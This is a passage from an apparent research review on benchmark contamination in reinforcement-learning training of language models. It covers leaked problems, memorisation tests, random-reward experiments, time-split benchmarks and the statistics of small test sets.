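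Removing all 156 problems shrank the set of roughly 10,000 by only about 1.6%. The one confirmed near-duplicate could have had only a small effect on the benchmark score, since each additional correct HumanEval problem adds about 0.6 percentage points. KodCode had reported 94 potentially contaminated questions in its larger collection and excluded problems for its own evaluation. The audit shows that users of a smaller version of the set can't assume those exclusions carried over.

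The researchers also examined code that other projects had published for training on this data. One project's data-loading program prepares every row without checking for benchmark overlap. Another project, GDPO, keeps any problem with at least three tests of a certain form, so it keeps the near-duplicate, which has six. Two more projects report using KodCode, but their published code doesn't include a program for loading coding data.

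These findings don't prove that any of the four projects trained on the near-duplicate. The first project's program can also load a local file, which its developers could have filtered beforehand. To settle the question, the four projects' developers would need to publish a list of the exact problems used in each training run.

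## Does overlap change what reinforcement learning appears to achieve?

In the few experiments that compare reinforcement learning with and without leaked benchmark problems, including the leaked problems has a small effect on benchmark scores and sometimes lowers them. These results are hard to interpret because the models may have learned the benchmark before reinforcement learning began.

### Training with and without leaked problems

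Huang and colleagues removed the leaks they had found in DeepScaleR and DAPO's problem set, then trained separate models on the original and cleaned versions. They started from two base models in Qwen3, a family of openly released models from Alibaba, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each run used GRPO for 500 steps. These are the scores in percent, first with the leaks and then without them:

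| Base model | Training set | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepScaleR | 58.7 → 58.1 | 6.3 → 6.3 | 4.3 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 14.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | 59.7 → 58.5 | 5.3 → 7.0 | 5.0 → 5.9 | 14.6 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | 73.0 → 75.9 | 16.9 → 23.4 | 14.2 → 17.1 | 24.4 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 79.4 → 77.7 | 28.1 → 28.4 | 21.7 → 22.7 | 29.4 → 29.6 |

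The average covers seven benchmarks and excludes MATH-500, which the researchers used to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each run.

All four averages rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points after the leaked problems were removed. Counting MATH-500, 21 of the 32 individual scores rose and 10 fell. Huang and colleagues suggest that leaked problems may be noisy or hard to learn from. They also suggest that gains on contaminated sets may come partly from memorised test problems, but if memorisation had added much, removing the leaks should have lowered the scores.

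The largest average gain, 1.7 points for the 8B model trained on DeepScaleR, depends heavily on one small benchmark, AIME 2024. That benchmark accounts for more than half of the total change, and without it the average rises by 0.9 points.

### Other explanations for the changes

Scores vary by chance because models sample their answers. Huang and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME problem, or 960 answers for AIME 2024. For two scores around 20%, the standard error of the difference is then at most about 1.8 points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 6.5 points. It could explain the 1.7-point fall in the MATH-500 score of the 8B model trained on DAPO's set. MATH-500 has 500 problems with four attempts each, so the standard error of the difference could be as high as 1.3 points.

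Chance also affects training, because runs with different random seeds generate different attempts and reinforce different solutions. Huang and colleagues report one training run for each setting and evaluate all models with the same random seed. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of computing time, since each took about three days for the smaller model and seven for the larger one on eight GPUs. Tu and colleagues warn that changes in seeds and decoding settings can move AIME scores up or down by 3 to 5 points. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore differ by 6.5 points. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds with a measure of the spread.

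The AMO-Bench results also support this caution. AMO-Bench is a set of olympiad-level problems released in October 2025, months after DeepScaleR, so DeepScaleR is unlikely to contain leaked copies. Yet the 1.7B model scored 2.8% on AMO-Bench after training on the original DeepScaleR and only 1.0% after training on the cleaned version. Most of that fall must have come from the different mix of training problems or from chance variation between runs, and both could also have affected the AIME 2024 scores.

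The paper also gives two sets of scores for the 8B model trained on the cleaned DAPO set. The average is 29.3% in the main results table and 29.6% in the table comparing training with and without leaks. Training with the leaks gives 29.4%, so cleaning appears to hurt according to the first table and help according to the second. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and a difference of 0.2 points can't support a conclusion either way.

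Removing leaked problems also changes the rest of the training. If all the known Omni-MATH problems were removed from DeepScaleR, the same schedule would pass through the remaining problems about 1.74 times instead of 1.59. The cleaned set would also contain fewer hard olympiad problems. A small model may never solve such a problem and so learn nothing from it. Replacing it with an easier one could improve training even if neither problem appears in a benchmark.

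Omni-MATH is not one of the experiment's eight benchmarks, although it shares some problems with them. Much of the comparison may therefore measure how useful olympiad problems are for practice, rather than the effect of practising on the test. Huang and colleagues' improved set, DAPO++, doesn't isolate that effect either, because they removed overlap and selected better practice problems at the same time. They replaced leaked problems with Math StackExchange questions that they had identified as learnable in earlier experiments.

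Choosing checkpoints by MATH-500 score could also favour the cleaned sets. If a training set contains MATH-500 problems, the checkpoint with the highest score may be the one that has memorised the most, not the best one for other benchmarks. MATH-500 is a fairer guide when the training set has been cleaned, so scores on the other benchmarks could improve even if the leaked problems were good training data.

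Another experiment by Huang and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that models learn little from leaked problems. They trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 22 sources. One source was the group they had labelled as benchmark problems, which covers Omni-MATH and AMC 2023. The model trained on it averaged 21.1% across all eight benchmarks, up from 15.5% for the base model. Only three sources gave a higher average.

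But practising on benchmark problems did not give the model a clear advantage on AMC 2023. Its score rose from 28.2% to 42.7%, while a model trained on Orca-Math, a set of synthetic word problems, reached 42.8%. The base model solved 80% of the AMC problems at least once in 32 attempts, so most were not too hard to provide a training signal. The full schedule would pass through the training group about ten times, but the chosen checkpoint may come from early in the run. The group may also contain only part of AMC 2023, because ATLAS assigns every problem to its earliest known source.

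*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment, also with mixed results. Adding benchmark questions to a short GRPO run lowered a Qwen2.5 model's average score from 40.5% to 39.7% but raised a Llama 3.1 model's from 35.4% to 37.6%.

### A base model that already knows the benchmark

Cleaning a problem set for reinforcement learning can't remove what a model learned in pre-training. If the pre-training data included MATH-500 problems from the web, the model's score on MATH-500 can reflect memorised problems even if the reinforcement-learning set contains none of them.

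Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models only the beginning of each benchmark question. For the marble problem, the first 60% of the words would be:

> A box holds 6 red and 4 blue marbles. Two marbles are drawn at

A model could guess that the next words are "random without replacement". It would have less reason to guess that the question then asks for the probability of two red marbles instead of one of each colour. If it reproduces hundreds of such endings word for word, it has probably seen the questions before.

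One example is a MATH-500 question that begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B generated the exact condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a question about divisors instead.

Wu and colleagues measured how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%:

| Base model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
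|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 41.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024, so they could not have seen the AIME 2025 exams from February 2025. They scored zero on long endings from those exams, which shows that standard contest wording alone doesn't let a model reproduce them. Shorter endings are easier to guess. Given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 questions exactly, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 10.0%.

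The researchers also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500, against 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because this Llama model answered only 1.6% even when given the complete questions in the same format. The chat-tuned version of Llama is a better comparison, and it answered 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the partial ones. Models can therefore guess or infer some answers without the full question, so reproducing a question's exact ending is stronger evidence of memorisation.

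Tu and colleagues ran the answer test on more Qwen3 base models, including the two that Huang and colleagues trained. Given 80% of each MATH-500 question, the 1.7B model answered 33.8% correctly and the 8B model 52.0%. On AIME 2025, each model answered only one of the 30 questions correctly. Part of the gap between the benchmarks comes from difficulty, since the 8B model rarely solves AIME 2025 problems even when it sees the full text. But difficulty can't explain why the same model reproduced the exact wording of so many MATH-500 questions in Wu and colleagues' test.

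Tu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen models are better at finishing questions in general. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 12.5% of the endings exactly, while a Llama model reproduced 19.9%. So Qwen's advantage on contest questions was not a general skill at completing text, although those questions may have more predictable endings than factual ones.

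A model that saw the benchmark problems in training can still score low on the partial-question test. The chat version of Qwen3-8B reproduced only 5.8% of the MATH-500 endings, compared with 32.0% for its base model. Later training can change how a model continues a text without removing everything it learned about the problem. Tu and colleagues note that the test can also miss reworded copies.

These results limit what Huang and colleagues' comparison can show. Their 8B base model could complete seven of the 30 AIME 2024 questions and about a third of MATH-500. Training on the cleaned problem sets could still make it better at recalling those answers. If the base model already knew a problem, leaving a second copy in the reinforcement-learning set might make little difference.

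### Clean training after earlier contamination

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether reinforcement learning on clean data can bring back memorised problems. They continued pre-training two versions of each of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version, they inserted five copies of each test problem from GSM8K and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, into the first 2 billion tokens. They trained the other version without the test problems. They then trained both versions with GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on the benchmarks' official training problems, which didn't include the test problems.

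The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test problems appeared in the training data, then fell back as training continued. By the end of pre-training, the two copies scored about the same. But after GRPO or fine-tuning, the contaminated copy was more than 2 points ahead in nearly every comparison, and up to 4 points ahead for the smallest model. A developer who checked only the pre-trained model could have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

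Individual gaps of this size are weak evidence. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two scores near 60% has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the scores are independent. The published error bars cover this kind of uncertainty but not variation between training runs. The gap went in the same direction across almost all the models and both benchmarks, which is stronger evidence.

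GRPO also gave the contaminated models an advantage on two related benchmarks, GSM-Plus and HumanEval, while fine-tuning mostly helped only on the leaked benchmarks. Kocyigit and Yildirim infer that reinforcement learning can turn leaked problems into more general skills. The GSM-Plus results provide limited support for this because its problems are altered versions of GSM8K problems, and knowing the original may help with the altered version. HumanEval is more independent of MBPP, but the researchers presented its tasks in the same format as the leaked MBPP problems, so familiarity with the format could explain part of the gain.

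### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a model already knows many of the answers, training might raise its score without teaching it mathematics. Experiments with deliberately useless rewards test this possibility.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, summarises a result from Shao and colleagues (2025). Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while training it with random rewards raised the score by 21.4. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

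Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of useless reward. A random reward was 1 or 0 with equal probability. An inverted reward went to wrong answers instead of right ones. The third went to attempts that matched a wrong answer the model often gave. Rewarding at random and rewarding common wrong answers both clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but did little for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B or harmed it.

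Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, but training on them with GRPO can still move a model in a consistent direction. Random advantages are positive as often as negative on average, so their effects would cancel out without GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value, or lowering it below 0.8 times that value, brings no further gain in the training objective.

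If a token has a probability of 0.85, its upper clipping limit is 1.02, which a probability can't reach, so clipping can restrain decreases but never increases. Over many updates, this favours tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping has little or no net effect on it. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, and they argue that random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

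A simpler explanation for some of the gain is that the model learns to handle the chat template, a fixed format that marks each speaker's turn. The base model never trained on this template and performs much worse with it. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. That 21.6-point difference is about the size of Shao and colleagues' gain from random rewards. The match could be a coincidence, since the set-ups may differ, but a model that only learned to cope with the template could show a gain of this size. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the apparent improvement to adapting to the template, although they also see it as a sign of memory recall.

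### New arithmetic problems

To rule out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. The program uses addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The problems have one to 20 steps. The researchers trained models on 700 five-step problems or 700 ten-step problems and kept 300 of each kind for evaluation.

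Many answers have long decimals, so a checker that required an exact match would rarely give a reward. Wu and colleagues instead used a reward that depends on the distance between the model's answer a and the reference answer b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. One of the problems has the answer 8586.000365…. An answer of 8586 earns about 0.9998, and an answer of 8587 earns about 0.5. Rewarding close answers gives the model something to learn from, but it can also hide a skipped step. In this problem, a model could ignore a complicated division and still earn almost the full reward.

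Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, and its average reward eventually exceeded the untrained model's best reward in 16 attempts. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers produced at most small, unstable gains, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. The researchers conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains on MATH-500.

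The experiment shows that useless rewards don't improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every task. It is weaker evidence that they worked on MATH-500 because of contamination, since the two tests differ in more than novelty. RandomCalculation requires long calculations with no words to interpret, while most MATH-500 problems require the solver to choose a method. Random rewards might strengthen an approach the model already has that helps with contest problems but not with long arithmetic. New contest problems of similar difficulty would be a closer comparison.

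### The debate in 2026

Later work has not settled the question. The review *Checking the Checkers* compares three explanations for the gains but does not choose one, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping strengthens Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Wu and colleagues argued that the gains came from memorised answers. A third group calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributed the gains to the strength of the starting model.

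*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination argument but also finds a second effect. Its partial-question tests on Qwen3-8B show the same pattern as those on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama and OLMo show no memorisation. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark with little sign of contamination, useless rewards produced a small gain. The model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, so the paper attributes that gain to skills the model already had, such as arranging a solution in a standard way. This effect could also raise MATH-500 scores, in which case memory would explain only part of the gain there.

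*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have observed contamination of the Qwen2.5-Math models only on evaluation sets such as MATH-500. It says its own training problems probably don't overlap with the models' earlier training data. It suggests that random rewards with clipping make the model more confident in its preferred answers. But a clean training set doesn't fix a contaminated evaluation set, because greater confidence will also help a model return answers it has memorised.

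*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses random rewards to study what models already know, distinguishes getting better at returning an answer from getting better at solving new problems. In a Qwen model, a gain on MATH-500 could reflect either. A developer could train such a model on a problem set with no benchmark overlap, see its MATH-500 score rise by 20 points, and still not know how much mathematics it had learned.

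### A comparison that would isolate the effect

To measure what leaked reinforcement-learning problems add, researchers would need a base model that had never seen the benchmark. The simplest way to ensure this is to write new problems after collecting all the model's training data. Researchers could then divide the new problems at random into groups A and B and prepare two reinforcement-learning sets. One would contain group A, and the other would contain the same number of unrelated problems, matched by topic and by how often the base model solves them. The sets would otherwise be identical, and both training runs would use the same number of steps.

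Both trained models would take a test on A and B. The effect of the leak would be:

(score on A − score on B, with A in training) − (score on A − score on B, without A in training)

Suppose the model that practised on A scores 48% on A and 40% on B, while the other model scores 41% on A and 40% on B. The leak added 7 points to the first model's score on A. Group B shows how much the training helped on similar problems that didn't leak, and the second model corrects for any difference in difficulty between the groups. The researchers would also need a set of problems that doesn't overlap with A or B for choosing checkpoints.

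Each version would need several training runs. If scores on a small benchmark varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. With ten runs each, it would be about 1.3. Three runs could therefore detect a large effect but would probably miss changes as small as most of those in Huang and colleagues' averages. Comparing A and B within each run would cancel some of the variation, and using several hundred problems instead of 30 would reduce it further.

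Combining the approaches of existing experiments would give four conditions: a base model with or without the test problems in its pre-training data, followed by reinforcement learning with or without them. Tao and colleagues, and Wang, Li and colleagues, put half of each benchmark into the reinforcement-learning data, but their starting models may already have been trained on some of the problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim controlled what the models saw during added pre-training but kept the test problems out of later training. If including the test problems in reinforcement learning raised scores only for the base model that hadn't seen them, cleaning the reinforcement-learning set would matter most for new benchmarks. If it raised scores for both base models, cleaning would matter for old benchmarks as well.

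## What do benchmarks built from newer problems add?

Benchmarks built from newer problems guard against leaks that a search of the reinforcement-learning data can't find. A model can't have trained on a problem written after its training ended, whether as an exact copy, a rewording or a passage in pre-training text that outsiders can't search. This protection fails when a new exam reuses an old problem. The newest sets are also small, so their scores are noisy.

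### Splitting problems by date

A time-split benchmark works in three steps:

1. Its maintainers record when each problem first became public.
2. An evaluator finds the latest date of anything in the model's training data, across every stage of training.
3. The evaluator scores the model only on problems that appeared after that date.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer collects pre-training text up to December 2024 and later adds an RLVR problem set from April 2025. The AIME 2025 exams took place in February, after the pre-training text was collected but before the date of the RLVR set, so they can't count as new for this model. Worked solutions written by another model also bring in that model's training data. Ficek and colleagues excluded problems from the programming olympiad IOI 2025 from their training data, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that wrote their worked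 solutions, came out in 2026 and may have been trained on them.

If a developer doesn't disclose the date, the model's release date is a safe substitute, provided that nobody updates the model afterwards.

LiveCodeBench applies the method to coding. Every task has a date, so an evaluator can choose a window that starts after a model's training data end. This makes the test smaller. The original collection, which ended in May 2024, averaged roughly 40 tasks a month, so a model whose data ended in February 2024 would have had about 120 new tasks from three months. Two LiveCodeBench scores are comparable only if they cover the same window.

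Yearly mathematics contests provide dated problem sets. The most commonly used are the AIME and the February contest of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe a platform that tests models on such contests within hours or a few days of each contest. They copy the problems from the official source, check them for errors, and collect four answers per problem from each model. The public leaderboard flags any model released after the contest.

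That flag applies to some of the platform's best-known results. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on AIME, HMMT and two other university-run contests from the first half of 2025, but OpenAI released the model in August, after all four contests. Contamination may not have affected its score, but the dates alone can't rule it out.

MathArena has since added ArXivMath, which draws on new research papers instead of exams. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a language model writes questions with definite answers from the abstracts of recent papers, then checks that each question is self-contained and that earlier work doesn't already answer it. A person reviews the result. Models get no web search or other tools on this set, because a date rule controls what a model saw in training but doesn't stop it from looking up the answers in public papers during the test.

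LiveMathematicianBench also draws on recent papers, with monthly sets of multiple-choice questions about theorems. It reports accuracy by month, which makes it easy to check for a drop at a particular date.

The strictest approach is to run a system during a live contest. Ficek and colleagues did this at IOI 2026, before the problems became public and under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Their system scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold-medal threshold was 361.12, and the best contestant scored 498.27.

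Nobody needed to search for exact copies of these problems, but outsiders have to trust the developers' account of the run, which was unofficial and unsupervised. The score also depends on how the trained model is run. On the 2025 problems, the general version of the same model scored 304 with single attempts and 502 when it could generate many programs, submit some of them and use the feedback to improve.

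### Which sets still separate strong models

By May 2026, the best models had nearly exhausted the school contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives these results:

| Benchmark | Problems | Date of problems | Best score | Value of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 | February 2026 | 97% | 3.3 points |
| HMMT February 2026 | 33 | February 2026 | 97% | 3.0 points |
| Apex Shortlist | 48 | January–August 2025 | 94% | 2.1 points |
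| Apex | 12 | January–August 2025 | 80% | 8.3 points |
| ArXivMath | 103 | January–April 2026 | 74% | 1.0 point |

A score of 97% on the AIME means missing about one problem, which leaves no room to rank the strongest models. ArXivMath left more room in May, when GPT-5.5 scored 74.1%, GPT-5.4 67.0% and the strongest open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 59.8%. Models released since then may score higher, which would leave less room.

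Apex is harder because it contains only difficult contest problems that every leading model tested in August 2025 failed. The Shortlist contains problems that at least one of those models failed and at least one solved. Those models therefore score low on Apex by construction, and later models have had time to train on the problems.

Models also had room to improve on coding benchmarks in late 2026. Ficek and colleagues tested models on LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate set of contest problems, and found scores from 17.6% to 83.8%. The two best models were 5.6 points apart. NVIDIA's October 2026 report on Nemotron 3.5 still gives results for the original LiveCodeBench and for Apex Shortlist.

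The AIME remains useful for weaker models, and researchers still use it to compare training methods. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) trains a small DeepSeek model with eight RLVR algorithms and tests it on the AIME exams of 2024, 2025 and 2026. On the 2026 exam, the eight results range from 19.5% to 23.9%, a difference of little more than the value of one problem.

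### What a fall in scores can show

A model that has memorized old problems should do worse on new ones, but a lower score can also mean that the new problems are harder.

Before training with any of the eight algorithms, the small DeepSeek model scored 20.9% on AIME 2024, 20.7% on AIME 2025 and 13.9% on AIME 2026. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, before the second and third of these exams. If the model had memorised AIME 2024, its score would probably have dropped on AIME 2025, but the two scores were nearly equal. The 6.8-point drop came between AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, which were both new to the model, so memory of the exam itself can't explain it. The 2026 exam may have been harder, or the drop may be due to chance.

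The nearly equal scores for 2024 and 2025 also don't prove that the model had never seen AIME 2024, because an easier exam in 2025 could have offset any advantage from having seen the 2024 problems.

Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for differences in difficulty. They matched the scores of people at the same rank, such as the top 1%, on the 2024 and 2025 exams and plotted a line through these pairs. A model should lie near the line if the two exams differ in difficulty for models as much as they do for people. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than the line predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps for HMMT were much smaller, perhaps because fewer training sets include it.

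The researchers conclude that AIME 2024 is heavily contaminated. The many gaps of 10 to 20 points are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models faced the same problems. If the 2024 exam suited language models better than people, all the models would lie above the line. QwQ-Preview-32B's larger gap is harder to explain this way, since an exam that suited models in general should have raised the other models' scores by a similar amount.

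The IOI score rose from 502 in 2025 to 535.4 in 2026, even though the human gold threshold fell from 438.3 to 361.12, which suggests a harder contest. Success on the older problems evidently did not depend on having seen them. But the developers had adapted the 2026 system specially for the contest, so the scores don't measure the same system.

Comparing models with different cutoff dates can separate memory from difficulty more cleanly. Suppose that two models take a dated set of coding problems:

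| Problems from | Model P, data to June | Model Q, data to December |
|---|---|---|
| January–June | 52% | 54% |
| July–December | 40% | 53% |
| The next January–June | 39% | 41% |

In this invented example, each model's score drops just after its own training data ends, which points to contamination. If the problems from July onwards were just harder, both scores would drop in July. Testing for memorised wording gives more direct evidence. For example, the Qwen models could complete long endings of problems from older contests but none from AIME 2025.

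### How much noise thirty problems leave

Any such comparison needs enough problems. For a model that solves half of all problems of a certain kind, the standard error of its score on 30 of them, with one attempt at each, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points

Researchers usually ask for several answers per problem and average the results. This reduces one source of noise and leaves another. Let q be the model's chance of solving a particular problem, n the number of problems and k the number of attempts at each. If the exam is a random draw from all the problems its authors might have set, then:

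variance of the score = (variance of q between problems) / n + (mean of q(1 − q)) / (n × k)

More attempts shrink only the second term. The first comes from which problems happened to be on the exam. Its size depends on how much q varies, as these standard errors for a 30-problem exam and a model that averages 50% show:

| Attempts per problem | Every problem always or never solved | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
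|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 9.1 points | 6.5 points |
| 32 | 9.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 9.1 points | 5.3 points |

If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, it gets the same score every time it repeats the test. That score looks perfectly precise, even though the model could easily score 9 points higher or lower on another exam of the same difficulty.

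Balunovic and colleagues calculate the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the score and N counts every answer, so four attempts at 30 problems count as 120 trials. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 4.6 points. This is a conservative estimate of how much the score would vary if the model retook the same exam. It understates the uncertainty about the score on a different exam, because four answers to one problem provide less information about other problems than one answer to each of four problems. For GPT-5's average over 130 problems, they report a 95% interval of ±2.4 points. If GPT-5 always gave the same result on a given problem, the interval for new problems would be about ±4.9 points.

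The noise matters less when two models take the same exam, since a hard set of problems lowers both scores. To rank models, Balunovic and colleagues use a paired permutation test, which calculates how often randomly swapping the two models' results on each problem would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Comparisons between years can't be paired this way because the problems differ. With two 30-problem exams, the standard error of the difference can reach 12.9 points for a model that scores about 50%, so a 10-point fall for a single model is weak evidence of a real difference.

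Adding problems reduces both terms. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) pools the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026 into 90 problems and takes 32 samples for each. At a score of 50%, the largest possible standard error from the choice of problems falls from 9.1 points for one exam to 5.3 for the pool. Adding earlier exams makes the score more stable but could bring back leaks. The experiments start from Qwen3 models, which came out in 2025, after AIME 2024 and before AIME 2026.

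Yearly contests add too few problems to resolve this trade-off soon. Reducing a score's standard error to 2 percentage points could take 625 problems, or about 21 years of AIME exams. ArXivMath grows faster, but its 103 problems from four months average about 26 a month, so one month's score is about as noisy as an AIME score.

### Old problems in new exams

A new exam can contain older problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found problems similar to 8 of the 30 on AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 on HMMT 2025.

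The first question of the 2025 AIME I asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. By the day after the exam, a web search had turned up an identical problem on Quora. That post could be a copy of the exam question, so its date needs checking before it counts as an earlier source.

This question is also easy to disguise. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first number divides the second only if it divides 56. With b above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70. A forum user could ask when b + 7 divides 9b + 7 without mentioning bases. An n-gram filter would miss this version, and a filter that compared final answers might too, because the forum answer could be "21 and 49" instead of 70.

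Balunovic and colleagues say the problems they found are mostly easy and don't affect the overall results. That is reasonable for strong models, which would solve easy problems anyway, but less certain for weak ones. Eight problems are worth 26.7 points, and a small model that scores 25% has solved the equivalent of seven or eight.

New benchmarks that are not exams can have the same fault. The clearest case is the problem about 1,997 real numbers that Huang and colleagues found in both DeepMath-103K and the later BeyondAIME, with a similarity of 0.9233. It would count as new under a rule based on release dates, but the number 1,997 suggests a much earlier origin, because olympiad authors often use the current year in a problem.

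The two versions also share the whole solution, so a model that had practised the forum version would have nothing left to work out in the benchmark. A sum of twelfth powers is largest when all but at most one of the numbers are at the ends of their allowed range. To reach the required total, 260 of them must be √3, 1,736 must be −1/√3 and the last must be 2/√3, which gives 189,548.

A time-split benchmark should therefore record the earliest known appearance of each problem, not just its own release date. Contest organisers help by vetting problems for originality, but the AIME 2025 matches show that vetting misses some.

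### How a new set becomes an old one

Problems that were too new to be in one model's training data may be in the next model's. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two months after the AIME and HMMT exams on which the model scored 97%. Unless its training data ended before February, those exams are not a time-split test for it. A table that lists only the exam name and score doesn't show whether the problems were newer than the model's training data.

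Testing a model soon after a contest still leaves a small gap in which a company could in principle update a model it serves online. Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely because training on new data takes much longer than the few hours or days they need to run their tests.

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its problems. If they repeatedly use one exam to choose between checkpoints, they will tend to keep whichever one happens to score well on it. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each one's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the variations are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points above the true level on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability, even though every problem was newer than its training data.

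The remedy is to select methods on one problem set and report results on another. Ficek and colleagues used IOI 2025 to select the training and inference methods for their contest system, then tested the finished system on IOI 2026. The IOI 2026 score is the better guide to performance on new problems, because those problems could not have influenced any of the choices.

### Using dates and searches together

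An overlap search can find the old problems that a date rule lets through. A search done before a problem set's release can't cover later benchmarks, but a developer who keeps an exact copy of the training set can repeat the search whenever a new benchmark appears. If the search starts from a 30-problem exam and retrieves five candidate matches for each problem, a language-model judge has to check only 150 pairs.

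*ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) checked 14,056 research-level problems collected for fine-tuning for 14-grams and 18-grams shared with several benchmarks, including ArXivMath and the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026. The check suits the AIME better than ArXivMath. One language model rewrote the collected problems to make them self-contained, and another wrote the ArXivMath questions from abstracts, so two problems based on the same theorem might not share 14 consecutive words. An embedding search with a judge would be more likely to find the match.

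The date rule, in turn, covers contamination that the search can't detect. If a problem is truly new, it doesn't matter how well a filter recognises rewordings or whether anyone can search the pre-training data. Neither method catches an old problem that entered the pre-training data in different words and then reappeared in a new exam. Searching the web for each new problem, as Balunovic and colleagues did, can expose some of these cases.

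An evaluator who finds matches can report the score with and without them. Removing the eight matched problems from AIME 2025 would leave 22, each worth 4.5 points. For a model that scored 50% on the full set, the standard error would rise from 9.1 points to as much as 10.7. The remaining problems would also be harder on average, so most models would score lower without the eight even if they had not memorised them.

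## How can a decontamination claim be checked?

When developers report that they searched a problem set and found no benchmark problems, either the set is clean or the search missed what was there. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs to know the filter's recall, the share of contaminated pairs that it flags. On Xin's labelled pairs of training and benchmark problems, exact matching had a recall of only 7% in the held-out group. If a set contains 20 contaminated problems and a filter has a 7% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that it finds none is:

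(1 − 0.07)²⁰ ≈ 0.23

Nearly a quarter of such sets would therefore pass as clean. At 30% recall, fewer than one in a thousand would.

Recall also helps to estimate what a filter left behind. If a filter removes R problems with precision p (the share of flagged pairs that are really contaminated) and recall r, then:

contaminated problems missed ≈ R × p × (1 − r) / r

For example, a filter that removes 200 problems with 90% precision and 60% recall has found 180 of about 300 contaminated problems and missed about 120. The estimate holds only if the labelled pairs resemble the overlap in the actual data.

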